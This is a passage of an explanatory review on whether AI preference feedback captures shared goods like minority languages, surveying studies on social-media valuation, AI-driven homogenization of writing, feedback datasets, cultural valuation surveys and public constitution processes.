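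Bursztyn and colleagues think fear of missing out is an important part of the explanation. They asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. In this group, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users mentioned being left out or a similar social worry. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction, and nearly as many mentioned entertainment. But when asked how it would feel to be the only person to deactivate, about a third of each platform's group said they wouldn't much mind. Fear of missing out was also more common on Instagram, although the gap between individual and joint valuations was larger for TikTok. The researchers accept that their evidence doesn't show that this fear is the main cause.

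The valuation of map apps fell under the joint question but stayed clearly positive. It should have turned negative too if students simply disliked technology companies, or if the joint question pushed everyone towards a ban. The individual question, unlike the joint one, did not allow prices below zero, which could have inflated the average individual valuation. But that average would still have been $38 even if every user who wanted no payment had really valued TikTok at −$210.

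The joint break never took place because the researchers did not recruit enough students. They had told students that it would happen if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, and they acknowledge that their wording may have come near to deception. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly. The sample is also self-selected. Among Instagram users who refused to join the deactivation study, 39% would have preferred a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who joined. A month's break also differs from abolition, and only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok.

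### From a shared harm to a shared language

The study shows that the same people can value the same thing positively or negatively, depending on whether other people's behaviour is fixed. Asking people to compare replies is much closer to asking the individual question than the joint one. A developer who saw only the individual valuation of $55 would conclude that TikTok was good for its users. The joint question produced a negative valuation, and students seem to have understood what it asked. After a chance to revise their answers, only about 3% still disagreed with the valuation those answers implied.

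However, TikTok is a collective harm, whereas a shared language is a collective good. In this comparison, TikTok corresponds to the majority language, and a campus without TikTok corresponds to a living minority language. The second match is odd because a TikTok-free campus consists of people *not* doing something together. It might leave more time for participatory goods, such as long conversations over dinner, but the experiment didn't measure those.

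The incentives may differ too. Students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when they assumed that others had received offers to leave, so an agreement to quit would be hard to keep. Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do. The language that needed sixty speakers was similar, except for a speaker whose choice was likely to decide the outcome. Marta and Ion's social evening was different, because once each expects the other on Tuesday, neither wants to go on Thursday. If a language works like their evening, asking people about a joint change and announcing that most of them want it might be enough. If it works like TikTok, people would also need a way to hold one another to the change.

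The study did not test any alignment method. Students priced an app, and nobody trained a model on their answers.

### When AI help makes a group's work more alike

Other experiments do involve AI, and test whether help that benefits each user reduces variety across the group. In an early example, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write eight-sentence adventure stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included whether a publisher might want the story, by 9.0%.

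Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by converting each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and comparing it with the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and five ideas by 0.72. The 0.87-point increase is a rise of about 1% from a baseline near 90. Doshi and Hauser point out that it is also 10.7% of the range between the most and least typical unaided stories, which some later accounts misreport as a 10.7% rise in similarity. They see signs of a social dilemma, in which writers do better individually by using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories.

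In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. They also raised the average similarity between Indian and American essays from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale with a maximum of 1, an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Indians moved towards Americans' unaided style (0.22 standard deviations) more than Americans moved towards Indians' (0.12).

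Some of the changes are easy to see in the essays. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with AI, described lights, sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would suit many festivals. The model always suggested Christmas first, but this had little visible effect on which festival people chose. Christmas was the subject for 3 of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI and 5 of the 36 who wrote with it.

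Agarwal and colleagues' statistical evidence is less certain than their tests suggest, because they treated thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations even though the same essay appears in many pairs. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, explain that standard tests understate the uncertainty in such data. In a separate check that doesn't compare pairs, a simple classifier could tell Indian from American essays 90.6% of the time when they were written without AI and 83.5% of the time when they were written with it.

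### Later replications and exceptions

Later studies mostly find the same loss of variety, but its size depends on how people use the AI. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the story experiment but had the model invent plots as ten different characters, including a Caribbean comedy lover, instead of giving it the same prompt every time. The 97 resulting stories showed no significant increase in similarity. Those written with one AI plot were slightly more varied than the unaided ones, though the sample was too small to settle whether AI increased variety. The result suggests that much of the original loss came from giving everybody similar ideas.

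It also matters which part of the work people leave to the AI. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 native and non-native English writers for metaphors about such things as a boring class. Metaphors became more alike when the AI suggested them, but not detectably so when people thought of their own and the AI only helped to explain them. Non-native writers produced a more varied collection than native writers when neither group used AI. That advantage was no longer detectable with AI suggestions, although the experiment could not show that the AI had reduced it. Non-native writers who used AI could choose to work with it in their own language. Those who did produced the most varied metaphors, but the language may not be the reason, since they were not assigned to use it. All the final metaphors were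 in English, so the experiment measured the variety of ideas, not the use of a language.

Rewarding originality can restore some of the variety lost when people write with AI. Jo and Raghavan ran two experiments in which people wrote short stories (200 participants) or advertisements for a camera (400 participants), with or without a chatbot they could use freely. Half could earn a bonus for quality and half for being original compared with other participants. The originality bonus made AI-assisted advertisements more varied on six of seven embedding measures but had no clear effect on the stories. Even with the bonus, work done with AI remained less varied overall than work done without AI. The bonus made each person's payoff depend partly on their effect on the group, which ordinary ratings of a single reply don't measure.

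The number of users matters as well. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces of work. If a share $x$ of people use AI, variety is

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{HH} + 2x(1-x)\,D_{HA} + x^2 D_{AA}$$

where $D_{HH}$ is the average difference between two unaided pieces, $D_{AA}$ between two AI-assisted ones, and $D_{HA}$ between one of each. Suppose these are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.65. Variety starts at 0.60, rises slightly to 0.606 when a tenth of people use AI, then falls to 0.55 when half do and 0.30 when everyone does. The first users add something unusual to the collection, and the loss comes only when many others do the same. Checking the effect of one user at a time could therefore give the wrong sign.

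Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 short stories or scientific hypotheses for each of eight tasks and eleven ways of working. Variety fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, hypotheses were more varied than without AI, and stories only slightly less so. Using five models and many personas also helped maintain variety in most cases. The researchers simulated different levels of adoption by mixing the collected texts, so they did not observe how people respond as AI use spreads around them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes some evidence from real use, a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved individual play while players converged on similar openings.

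### Whether variety is a participatory good

Variety across a collection of stories is a public good, at least if anyone can read them, but it isn't participatory, because a reader could enjoy it alone. Although it takes many writers to produce, the writers in these experiments never met or read one another's work, and none of them needed to care whether the collection was varied.

Much of the value of Diwali itself lies in lighting the lamps and worshipping with family and others. But the experiment measured descriptions of the festival, and people can still celebrate it even if essays about it become bland. The emails to a boss come closer to a participatory good, because a respectful form of address works only if both people recognise it. When Agarwal and colleagues trained their classifier on the emails alone, AI suggestions reduced its accuracy from 83% to 60%. This suggests that national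 styles of asking for leave became harder to tell apart, but nobody tested whether bosses found the emails less respectful.

A participatory good can require people to become more alike. Speakers of a language have to use largely the same words, and members of a choir have to sing the same piece. If an assistant got a village's teenagers to message each other in the local language, their messages might become more similar while the shared good grew stronger. The more relevant danger for a minority language is that its speakers become harder to distinguish from the majority. The comparison between Indian and American writers is therefore more informative here than a general loss of variety among stories.

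### The missing experiment

The social media study measured how people value a joint change, but it did not involve training AI. The writing experiments involved AI, but participants were not asked what they would give up to keep their community's work distinctive. Nobody appears to have combined the two by asking the same annotators to judge single replies and then policies for their whole community.

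Researchers could compare individual with collective valuations among bilingual speakers in several small towns, where they could realistically recruit most of the speakers. Annotators would start with the usual task of choosing between two replies, here one in each language. The minority-language reply would be more fluent in some pairs, less fluent in others, and equally fluent in the rest. This would separate a preference for good writing from a preference for either language.

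The same people would then value a four-week change in an assistant's default language. They would say how much they would pay, or want to receive, if only their own assistant switched to the minority language. They would answer again assuming everyone else's had switched, and finally choose a policy for all the participants, including themselves. The researchers would control the settings, so they could allow negative prices in every question and avoid the mismatch in the TikTok study. The researchers would also need to carry out some of the choices in whole towns, so that answers to the joint question had real consequences.

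Two comparisons would help interpret the answers. Annotators could value a private feature, such as on-screen text size, for which individual and joint valuations should be nearly the same. They could also value a policy under which the assistants improved a free dictionary without encouraging anybody to speak the language. If they valued this policy as highly as more conversation with their neighbours, they would seem to care mainly about the public side of the language, not the participatory side.

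To test alignment methods directly, the researchers could train one reward model on the choices between replies and another on those choices plus the policy answers. They could then check which better predicted the policies that a separate group of speakers chose for their town. Simulated speakers would be a poor substitute for real ones. When Dong and Yakura had language models imitate their participants from each person's age, education, first language and other details, every simulated collection of metaphors was less varied than every human one.

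Some speakers may resent putting a price on their language, so the experiment should begin with a choice that involves no money, as Bursztyn and colleagues did. Judging replies first might affect how annotators answer the policy questions, so some should answer those questions first. The experiment could show in four weeks what people will give up for a policy, but not whether the policy keeps a language in use, which would take far longer to observe.

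The most important result would be the share of annotators who prefer majority-language replies but would give something up for a minority-language policy. With 200 annotators, the margin of error on that share would be at most about seven percentage points, or somewhat more if people in the same town tend to answer alike. A large share would mean that ordinary feedback had missed these annotators' preference for the policy. If most annotators who prefer majority-language replies also rejected the policy, their choices between replies would have represented them correctly, and a developer that promoted the minority language anyway would be overruling them.

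## What surveys and feedback datasets record

Until someone runs such an experiment with bilingual speakers, the available evidence comes from surveys and datasets collected for other purposes. What people's answers reveal depends heavily on the question. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied 42 multilingual students, mostly from Curaçao and Aruba. The most common preference was Papiamentu, the local creole, with family and friends, Dutch at university, and English with AI. A developer that asked only about AI would correctly conclude that these students tend to prefer English with AI, but would learn almost nothing about whether they want to keep speaking Papiamentu to one another.

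### The questions behind Community Alignment

Community Alignment, the dataset Wojtowicz and colleagues used to test their welfare guarantees, is one of the largest public collections of comparisons between AI replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built it at Meta and describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made 233,319 comparisons, choosing the best of four replies each time. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

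The instructions began with "Personal Opinion Only" and told annotators to rely on their own preferences and ignore "what you think the company or others might value". This avoids the confusion Coyne describes over whom annotators are answering for, but it also prevents a speaker who follows the instructions from answering on behalf of her village. She can still act on her own wish that the village keep its language, but only if the replies differ in a way that affects the language.

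The replies would rarely differ in that way. Zhang and colleagues prepared some of the prompts themselves, on topics such as travel, professional writing and life advice. They excluded politics and human rights from these prompts, which probably ruled out most questions about language policy. In the other prompts, annotators could raise anything that mattered to them, including family, religion and culture. A speaker could have asked how to get her children to use her language at home. But the four replies would then all have been advice to one parent, and her choice among them would not show what she would give up to keep the language in use around her.

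The prepared prompts came only in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so a bilingual speaker of Breton or Sardinian would have seen them in French or Italian. All annotators also had to read their instructions in English. The written explanations that accompany 44% of the comparisons are probably the best place to look for shared goods, because annotators can mention other people there even when none appear in the replies.

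### Why similar replies hide differences

Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the same five countries, through the polling company YouGov. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. For most prompts, the replies differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in worldwide survey data. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" to "self-expression". "Survival" here means economic and physical security, not the survival of a culture.

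People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge where each answer fell on the two dimensions. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered. The other 59% made choices that leaned towards values the models' answers seldom expressed, though they didn't necessarily dislike what the models wrote.

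This uniformity matters for training because developers usually get candidate replies by sampling a model several times. In the paper's example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model rarely writes the religious reply, both groups have to choose among secular ones, and developers can't learn about this difference from their choices. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled replies included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival-oriented one.

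Zhang and colleagues' remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. To test the effect on training, they had an AI judge choose replies that favored a particular value, for example the more traditional reply, and trained models on its choices. A small Llama model trained by direct preference optimization on ordinary candidates from one model beat its original version on traditional values 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. It won 56% of the time when trained with candidates from 21 different models, and 81% with the deliberately varied candidates.

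The remedy could also help with shared goods, since people cannot choose a reply that nobody shows them. But wider variation among individuals does not amount to representing a shared good. A thousand readers may have very different tastes in poetry without sharing anything. A village's language is a shared good even if everyone there wants to keep it and their preferences don't vary at all.

Even the survey prompts that contrasted individualist replies with collectivist ones recorded only a general attitude towards groups. If someone preferred the advice to put family first, we still wouldn't know which practices they share with whom, or whether they would want to continue those practices if the others stopped. A better adaptation of the method would ask a model for four policies that differ in who ends up speaking the language to whom, and let people choose among them.

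### Whether the answers are stable

All of this assumes that annotators have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the answers. They draw on a long line of research showing that people can give opinions they don't hold, or form them on the spot in response to a question's wording.

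In PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations with AI models, the researchers found 44 cases where an annotator scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a routine response to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning that no real preference lay behind the scores, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These proportions cover only inconsistent scores, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in feedback overall.

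A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing, 71% of rating pairs were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent annotators also tended to be more lenient, so their errors did not cancel out. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The scale could explain part of this gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore remove some sincere lenient opinions along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open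 whether such filtering produces better reward models.

These consistency checks wouldn't catch the problem in the tax-letter case, because the raters would choose the more fluent reply every time. For a shared good, the checks could even make the data worse. The forty families would avoid a French class of three but would all enrol in a school with thirty other children. An analyst who treated the two enrolment questions as rewordings of each other would find every family inconsistent and might discard their answers. To avoid this, the question has to specify what other people will do, and the analyst should test whether answers are stable with that held fixed.

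### Ratings by demographic group

Developers can also record who gave each answer. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports how 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. People who rated the same reply disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

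The researchers then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on men's. GPT-4o mini did the scoring, so "better" partly reflects how that model rates emotional awareness, which may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'.

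Technical choices had larger effects. Training on every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. Some of that gain may come from having more training data, because about three people rated each reply and a majority vote reduces their ratings to one. A five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. Direct preference optimization also did much better than an alternative that scores several of a model's own replies against one another.

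This is good evidence that majority voting discards useful information and that it matters whom a developer asks. But members of a demographic group may not share any practice. The women in this study rated replies separately, had probably never met one another, and disagreed a good deal. A developer who labeled the ratings of minority-language speakers in the same way would learn how their tastes in replies differ from other people's, but would still not have asked them what they want to keep doing together.

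### Votes inside a community

In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF detaches people's values from the situations in which they hold them. They propose collecting judgments together with information about the situation. Online forums already do something like this, because members vote on comments in a setting whose customs they know.

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) used Reddit votes to predict which of two comments a forum would prefer. They first had a large language model rewrite comments to make them, for example, more or less formal without changing their meaning. They then trained small models on these rewrites to recognise 19 attributes, including politeness, sarcasm and values such as tradition and security. The final model learned how much weight each forum gives each attribute.

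Across 45 forums, the attribute-based model picked the comment with more net votes 84.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the votes. Most of this advantage came from the votes rather than the attributes, since an ordinary reward model trained on the same forums reached 80.9%. The weights generally made sense. For example, length had a large weight in a forum where people answer history questions in depth, as did supportiveness in a forum for people whose parents were narcissists.

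Feedback from inside a shared setting can therefore reflect shared norms, including some that would make no sense elsewhere. In the forum r/AskOuija, members answer a question by posting one letter each until they have spelled out a reply. A rater working alone would have no reason to prefer the letter "G" as an answer. PrefPalette predicted the votes there correctly 90.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% for GPT-4o. The game is a small-scale participatory good, and the votes record what its members consider good play.

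The votes don't show how much the players would mind if the forum closed. Someone who would be heartbroken and someone who was just passing through can each cast one vote for the same letter. People who have left the forum no longer vote. Li and colleagues also caution that votes may measure local popularity more than desirability. Norms and topics change as well, and the model's accuracy fell to 69.3% when Li and colleagues tested it on votes from a later period.

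A forum in a minority language would still be a much better source of feedback than the tax-letter task. Members would presumably vote for good comments in that language, even if they preferred to deal with officials in another. An assistant trained on those votes could learn to join in the discussions properly, but the votes would not show whether it should encourage people to use the language elsewhere.

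### What speakers want from language technology

Surveys of speakers at least cover the language. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, asked 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages how useful they would find various tools for their dialect. Voice assistants that understand dialect were the most popular, with 71% in favour, but only 48% wanted assistants that answer in it. For chatbots the figures were 52% and 34%. A developer that made its assistant reply in dialect by default would therefore give many of these speakers a feature they had not asked for.

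Most respondents (59%) opposed spellcheckers for their dialect. Several said they wanted to write exactly as people speak where they live, and that a spellchecker would push them towards an arbitrary standard. Their objection is partly a private annoyance, but it also concerns a shared practice, since a widely used spellchecker could change how a whole region writes.

Two other questions in the survey come closer to separating personal from collective effects. While 54% thought more technology would make their dialect more attractive to younger people, only 31% said they would use it more themselves. Questions only about people's own behaviour would therefore have missed a benefit that many expected for others. However, nobody asked respondents what they would give up for that benefit.

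The main question also leaves unclear whose needs respondents had in mind. Blaschke and colleagues considered adding "Would you use *X* if it existed?" to separate people's own needs from what they thought their community needed, but left it out to keep the survey short. Someone who called a tool useful may have been thinking of herself, her grandchildren or the dialect. The respondents were also volunteers, and about a third were active in preserving their dialect, although excluding that third barely changed which tools ranked highest.

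*What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto et al., 2025) reports 811 valid survey responses from speakers of 70 local languages. On a scale of importance from 0 to 1, search tools scored 0.86, machine translation 0.77 and digital assistants 0.66. The most popular translation direction was from the local language into Indonesian. These priorities suggest that people mainly wanted access to information and to speakers of other languages, which a tool can give one person even if nobody else in the community uses it.

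Speakers of threatened languages rated digital assistants about 9% higher than the whole sample did, while speakers of the most endangered languages rated them 14% lower. Only 17 respondents were in the most endangered group, so the difference could easily be chance. Blaschke and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 37 creole speakers in which those most proficient in the local prestige language were less interested in creole technology. The speakers in the tax-letter case might well report less interest too, whatever they wanted for their language's future.

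Sociolinguists ask about a language as a whole. *The Objective and Subjective Ethnolinguistic Vitality of West Frisian* (Kuipers-Zandberg and Kircher, 2020) compares the actual condition of a minority language in the Netherlands with how strong people perceive it to be. These perceptions matter for a shared good because speakers have less reason to start a conversation in Frisian if they expect nobody to answer in it. A developer would need to ask people both whether they believe the language is thriving and whether they want it to thrive.

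### Putting a price on a culture

In a contingent valuation survey, economists estimate what people would give up for a public project by describing it and asking whether they would support it at a given cost. The studies that come closest to valuing a minority language are about heritage and, in one case, an entire culture.

In *The Existence Value of a Distinctive Native American Culture*, Carson, Hanemann and Whittington (2020) asked 1,000 Americans about the Hopi, whose reservation in Arizona is running out of water. They told respondents that without more water many Hopi would have to leave and give up their traditional way of life, which centres on growing corn and other crops for food and ceremonies. They then asked whether respondents would support Congress bringing water to the reservation if it cost their household $5 a year for five years. At that price, 76.4% said yes.

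Carson and colleagues estimate from this that the survival of Hopi culture is worth about $3 billion to other Americans, compared with roughly $900 million for the water supply. They multiply $25, or about $22 after allowing for interest, by nearly 129 million households. Not every household agreed to pay that much, but they argue that the average is probably higher because many who said yes would have paid more. Even if those who said yes would pay no more than $5 a year and everyone else would pay nothing, which is their most cautious assumption, the total is more than $2 billion.

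This question suits a shared good much better than a choice between two replies does, because it describes two futures for a community and everyone knows that the project will go ahead for all or for none. The answers are still hard to interpret as a price for the culture alone. Respondents were also told that the Hopi are poor, that coal mining used up much of their water, and that the government has paid for water in cities such as Phoenix, so some may have said yes out of fairness.

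Responses also depend on how a survey describes what will happen if the good is not provided. Jusypenko points out in *What Happens Without Conservation?* that heritage surveys often leave respondents to guess. If a developer asked speakers what they would pay for an assistant in their language, some might assume that the language would die without the assistant and others that it would survive.

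Adding up what each person says they would pay for an outcome can show that the group values it at more than it costs, but the total applies only to that outcome. If thirty speakers would each pay $100 for a weekly conversation evening that all the others attend, the full evening is worth $3,000 to them. This doesn't show that an evening with three people is worth $300, because nobody said they would pay anything for that. What people would pay also depends on their income, so a poorer person who cares more can still count for less.

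A large total can also obscure how much a culture matters to the people who take part in it. Carson and colleagues set out to measure only the value of Hopi culture to outsiders, and say that the benefits to the Hopi themselves would be additional. There are fewer than 5,000 Hopi households, so if each valued the survival of its culture at $10,000, this would add less than 2% to the $3 billion. Outsiders are valuing a public good that they can appreciate from a distance, but the Hopi would lose the ceremonies and farming they do together.

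Researchers can survey the participants themselves. Kotoky and Buragohain (2025), in *Investigating Information Bias in Contingent Valuation*, asked residents of Majuli, a river island in India, about paying to preserve the island's *satras*, religious institutions that flooding and erosion threaten. Participants and outsiders can give opposing answers. Carson and colleagues describe research in Queensland, Australia, in which Aboriginal people placed a positive value on high levels of protection for their cultural sites, while other Australians placed a negative value on high levels and favoured only small increases. If researchers added the two groups' values together, the number of outsiders they included could determine whether the total favoured strong protection.

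## Trials that ask groups instead of separate individuals

People who answer a survey separately can't propose questions or respond to each other's answers. Several projects have let participants write rules for a model, judge one another's values or revise a joint statement. A participant could use any of these to bring up the future of her language, even if no developer had thought to ask about it.

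### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative of the country by age, gender, income and geography, but it excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not meet, which left 275.

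Polis sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. To score a statement $s$, the organisers multiplied the share of each group that agreed with it:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2})$$

A statement scores 0.81 if 90% of each group supports it, and 0.70 if everyone in the first group and 70% of the second support it. The organisers set the effective cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas (95) as the one Anthropic already used.

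This rule protects each opinion group from principles it dislikes, but it gives no group a way to add a principle that matters only to its own members. In the worked model, 98.2% of speakers and 42.6% of other users chose to protect the minority language. Even if Polis had put the speakers in their own group, protection would have scored only 0.42. To be adopted, it would have needed support from about 74% of the other users. Polis might not have grouped the speakers together, because they may disagree with one another about most of what an AI should do.

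*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. An opinion group can block a principle that most people support, but a minority scattered across the groups has only its members' individual votes. The constitution also does not record the votes against the principles it includes.

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing replies, which produced 75 principles. They trained two models by constitutional AI, one on the public principles and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which only the public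 principles mention.

So public input can change a model's behaviour. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether models follow individual principles.

### What the principles leave out

None of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) names a language, a ritual or any other particular shared practice. The closest is principle 45, which favours the reply that, among other things, most "helps communities flourish together". One of the organisers' starting statements was that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities, but the final list has nothing similar. Anthropic's own 58 principles mention language only as a ground on which the model should not discriminate.

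These omissions are weak evidence about what people value, because the organisers asked a general American sample for chatbot rules and most participants probably had no small language in mind. But the omissions do show what guidance a model trained on the resulting rules would have. In the tax-letter case, rule 17 favours the reply that is easiest to understand and rule 56 the one that is "more convenient", so both would probably favour the majority language. Rule 45 might favour the minority language, but the model would have to infer whether a letter to the tax office can help a community flourish.

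Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that principles like these are too vague to guide a model reliably, an objection Edelman and colleagues also made later. One public principle is to choose the reply with "the most good qualities". Huang and colleagues concede that people can agree on a principle while disagreeing about how to apply it, and that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

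A written principle can be specific, such as one telling the assistant to answer bilingual users in the minority language unless they ask it not to. But a rule that specific would give people more to disagree with, and the scoring system rewards statements that both opinion groups accept. A cut-off based on broad agreement therefore tends to favour vague principles, which are the hardest to apply.

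### Public input since 2024

OpenAI's later exercise was closer to ordinary feedback. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English. They ranked four replies to each of at least five prompts OpenAI selected, and explained their choices, in their native language if they liked. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written guidelines for how its models should behave.

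Where participants disagreed with OpenAI's guidelines, researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some and deferred or rejected others, and participants did not vote on the final proposals. The company left disagreements among participants for future research. It also says the study was "designed to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts", without necessarily considering wider social effects. A participant could have explained that she wanted her language to survive, but OpenAI would have had to infer a policy from her remark. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

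Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in January 2026. Its credits list company staff, several Claude models and other contributors, and acknowledge external reviewers, but mention no public vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, explains that the document replaced a concise list of principles with an extended account of why Claude should behave in certain ways. An account with reasons could describe a shared practice much better than a one-line principle, but a thousand people voting on separate sentences would find it harder to write such an account than a list of principles.

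*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that citizens repeatedly draft, test and revise the constitution for a sovereign model, meaning one that a country develops for itself. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision on using a minority language with young people could then stay in the text as contested, whereas the Polis cut-off would have removed it. The model would still need some way to decide which language to use. The evidence so far comes from simulated citizens. The process withstood bad actors making up half of the citizens, provided that three-quarters of the deliberating body meant well.

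### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues designed the moral graph to replace vague principles with values tied to particular situations. They tested it with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, using three deliberately contentious prompts. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework.

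Each participant chose a prompt and discussed it with a chatbot built on GPT-4. People often began with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot then asked what they paid attention to when they made similar choices, or asked for a story about a time they had lived by the value. It set aside considerations that were only a means to something else and put the rest on a *values card*, which has a title and a short list of things for the model to attend to. One card about honesty, for example, lists the limits of the model's evidence, and another lists chances to speak from the heart. The process produced a card for 97% of participants, and software merged cards that expressed the same value.

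GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that their real aim was a sense of achievement, and that sparking curiosity is a better way to reach it. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

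The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them, to find the values that should guide a model. Suppose ten people judge value B wiser than value A, and ten others judge value C wiser than B. Counting direct votes would tie B and C, but PageRank ranks C first because it also counts B's support from A toward C.

Ranking values with PageRank could help people who know a subject well. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is only one value on one prompt, but if the same thing happened with a minority language, the speakers' experience could influence the result even if they were few.

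### Whether a community's value can be a node

Each node in the graph starts as a card that one person produced in conversation, so a community cannot enter a value collectively, although several people may turn out to share one. The card can still be about other people. For example, a speaker might want an assistant to look for moments when a child could ask a grandparent for a word instead of asking the assistant. A card with that instruction would describe a participatory good, and a model could act on it far more easily than on "helps communities flourish together".

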